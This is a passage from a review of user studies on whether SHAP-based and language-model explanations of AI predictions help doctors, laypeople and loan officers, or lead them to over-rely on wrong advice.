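The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both a benefit and a harm in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They saw an AI's prediction alone, with text from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. According to the article, adding an explanation may do more harm than good in some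 situations.

Neither of these studies was about SHAP values, so they can't show whether a clinical explanation of the values makes doctors more accurate.

Lay users probably need plain-language explanations too, since they know even less about what the numbers mean, but the gains in accuracy may not carry over to them. A doctor who reads that an enzyme level is dangerously high can compare this with what they know about the patient, while the patient usually has to take it on trust. The two doctors who tried *ContextualSHAP* could already interpret the charts and wanted shorter text, whereas the laypeople relied on the text for context.

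Eight of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* favored combining several explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP values first, with counterfactuals a click away. The interviews about Alex suggest that lay users would also need to know which questions each explanation can answer.

### Fluent explanations of wrong predictions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether explanations and conversation help people recognize bad advice. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answers. The AI was right on seven of the ten.

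One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot that they controlled with buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the chatbot also referred to the features its members had considered important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and described it in its own words. The table shows average percentages for each group.

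| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct decisions | Final agreement with the AI | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 74 | 57 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 29 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67 | 89 | 23 |
| Chatbot with buttons, using their own reasons | 64 | 85 | 26 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63 | 89 | 11 |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI significantly more often, but none significantly improved their decisions. With explanations, people who started with a wrong answer tended to accept the AI's right one more often, though this increase was significant only for the first chatbot with buttons. People who started with the right answer also gave it up more often when the AI was wrong.

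The evidence that explanations of any kind increased reliance on wrong advice is stronger than the evidence that fluent conversation increased it further. The GPT-4 chatbot looks the most harmful, and its 11 percent is significantly lower than the dashboard's 29 percent. But the AI made only three mistakes, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 57 percent of the time with both the GPT-4 chatbot and the dashboard. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their hypotheses.

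He and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group understood the features least well. They measured understanding by comparing the three features people said had influenced their own decision with the ones that had the largest SHAP values. This is a doubtful measure, because someone can know which features the model relies on and still prefer to consider others.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, looked more directly at wording. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o's own predictions were right about 70 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

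The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive explanation had a similar but not quite significant effect, and the extremely persuasive one may have put people off. A lender therefore can't prevent excessive reliance just by telling a language model to avoid persuasive language.

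In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. The explanations were GPT-4o's reasons for its own predictions, so they weren't based on SHAP values. An explanation based on SHAP values would at least have to match the model's calculations, but it would still give reasons for a wrong prediction.

Written explanations can sometimes help people notice an AI's mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with the help of an AI, its explanations and some evidence. They reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5 percent) than when it was wrong (48.1 percent), and one said that reading them sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. The difference is modest and self-reported. These participants could also check the explanations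 against the evidence, as a loan officer could check them against an applicant's documents.

A persuasive text is riskier for the loan officer than for the refused applicant, because only the officer has to decide whether to follow the model. Asking officers to record their own decision first may not protect them enough, since participants in He and colleagues' study did this and still gave up right answers. The main risk for an applicant is that a plausible story will discourage them from contesting a mistake, which none of these experiments tested. For a model with four features, the lender could avoid invented reasons by writing a few fixed sentences and having ordinary software fill in the numbers.
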